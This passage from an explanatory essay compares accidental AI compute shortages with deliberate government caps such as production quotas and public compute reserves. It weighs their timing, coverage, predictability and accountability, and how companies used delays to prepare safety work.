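That is roughly three-quarters of a normal year's progress, so the company would still be about three months behind. The jump happens in both cases, but in the second the shortage also causes a lasting delay. AI would end up further ahead than without the shortage only if scarcity made researchers efficient enough to more than make up for the missing experiments. The Chinese developers' experience suggests that this is unlikely.

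Unmet demand doesn't seem to have caused much of a jump so far. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed after it got more chips, although unpopular models and strong competition may have hidden a backlog.

Even a jump that only restores the original path can be harmful, because people miss the chance to learn from models of intermediate ability. But if they spend the delay preparing, they may still be better off than with steady growth.

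### A shortage and a deliberate cap

A government that wanted to slow AI could create a shortage on purpose. Sastry and colleagues discuss two ways to do it without endorsing either. A quota would limit how much AI compute chipmakers could produce each year. Under a compute reserve, a public body would buy most or all of the leading chips at market prices, then sell or lease them at the pace it considered safe.

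Like an accidental shortage, a quota would raise prices and hurt those who already struggle to afford compute, while giving the government little control over who got the chips. It would also discourage investment in factories, so lifting it might not bring more chips for several years. A reserve would keep factories busy, and its managers could turn away buyers they hadn't vetted. But it would be expensive, its chips would lose value in storage, and a sudden release could create the overhang that critics fear.

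In principle, a deliberate cap could be better timed than a shortage. Shortages tend to come when a product is popular, whether or not it is dangerous. A reserve could hold back chips when tests revealed a new danger and release them when safeguards improved. A cap would still act slowly, because it wouldn't affect chips already in use. By contrast, the export order of June 2026, which targeted two particular models, worked the same day.

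The comparison between shortages and caps is less one-sided on coverage. A memory shortage affects buyers in every country, including those whose governments would never agree to a cap. A national cap leaves foreign competitors free to continue, and the November rule on remote access shows how much a government has to know about data centres abroad to prevent evasion. But in a shortage, companies choose who goes without and can protect their own research, which a well-designed cap could include.

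Companies can't plan with much confidence for when a shortage will end. Anthropic's peak-hour limits, for example, ended because a rival happened to have chips to rent. A reserve, by contrast, could announce its next decision in advance. Sastry and colleagues imagine one that reviews the evidence every six months and fills only half of each order if AI is moving too fast. But governments also change their minds, as the United States did about its own reporting threshold, so the predictability of a cap depends on the politics behind it.

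In a shortage, chipmakers, cloud companies and local voters all influence the pace of AI, but none of them has to weigh its dangers. A cap on compute would let officials whom the public can hold to account set the pace. Societies rarely grant officials that much power over a whole technology, and officials could abuse it, for example to favour certain companies.

The biggest difference may be in how people use the time. OpenAI assigned nobody a particular task during its short delays, whereas Anthropic put selected defenders to work while it withheld Claude Mythos Preview. The defenders found flaws, but much faster than anyone could fix them. The managers of a reserve could tell companies and governments which safety measures they wanted before the next release of chips, but they would still need enough people to carry out those measures.
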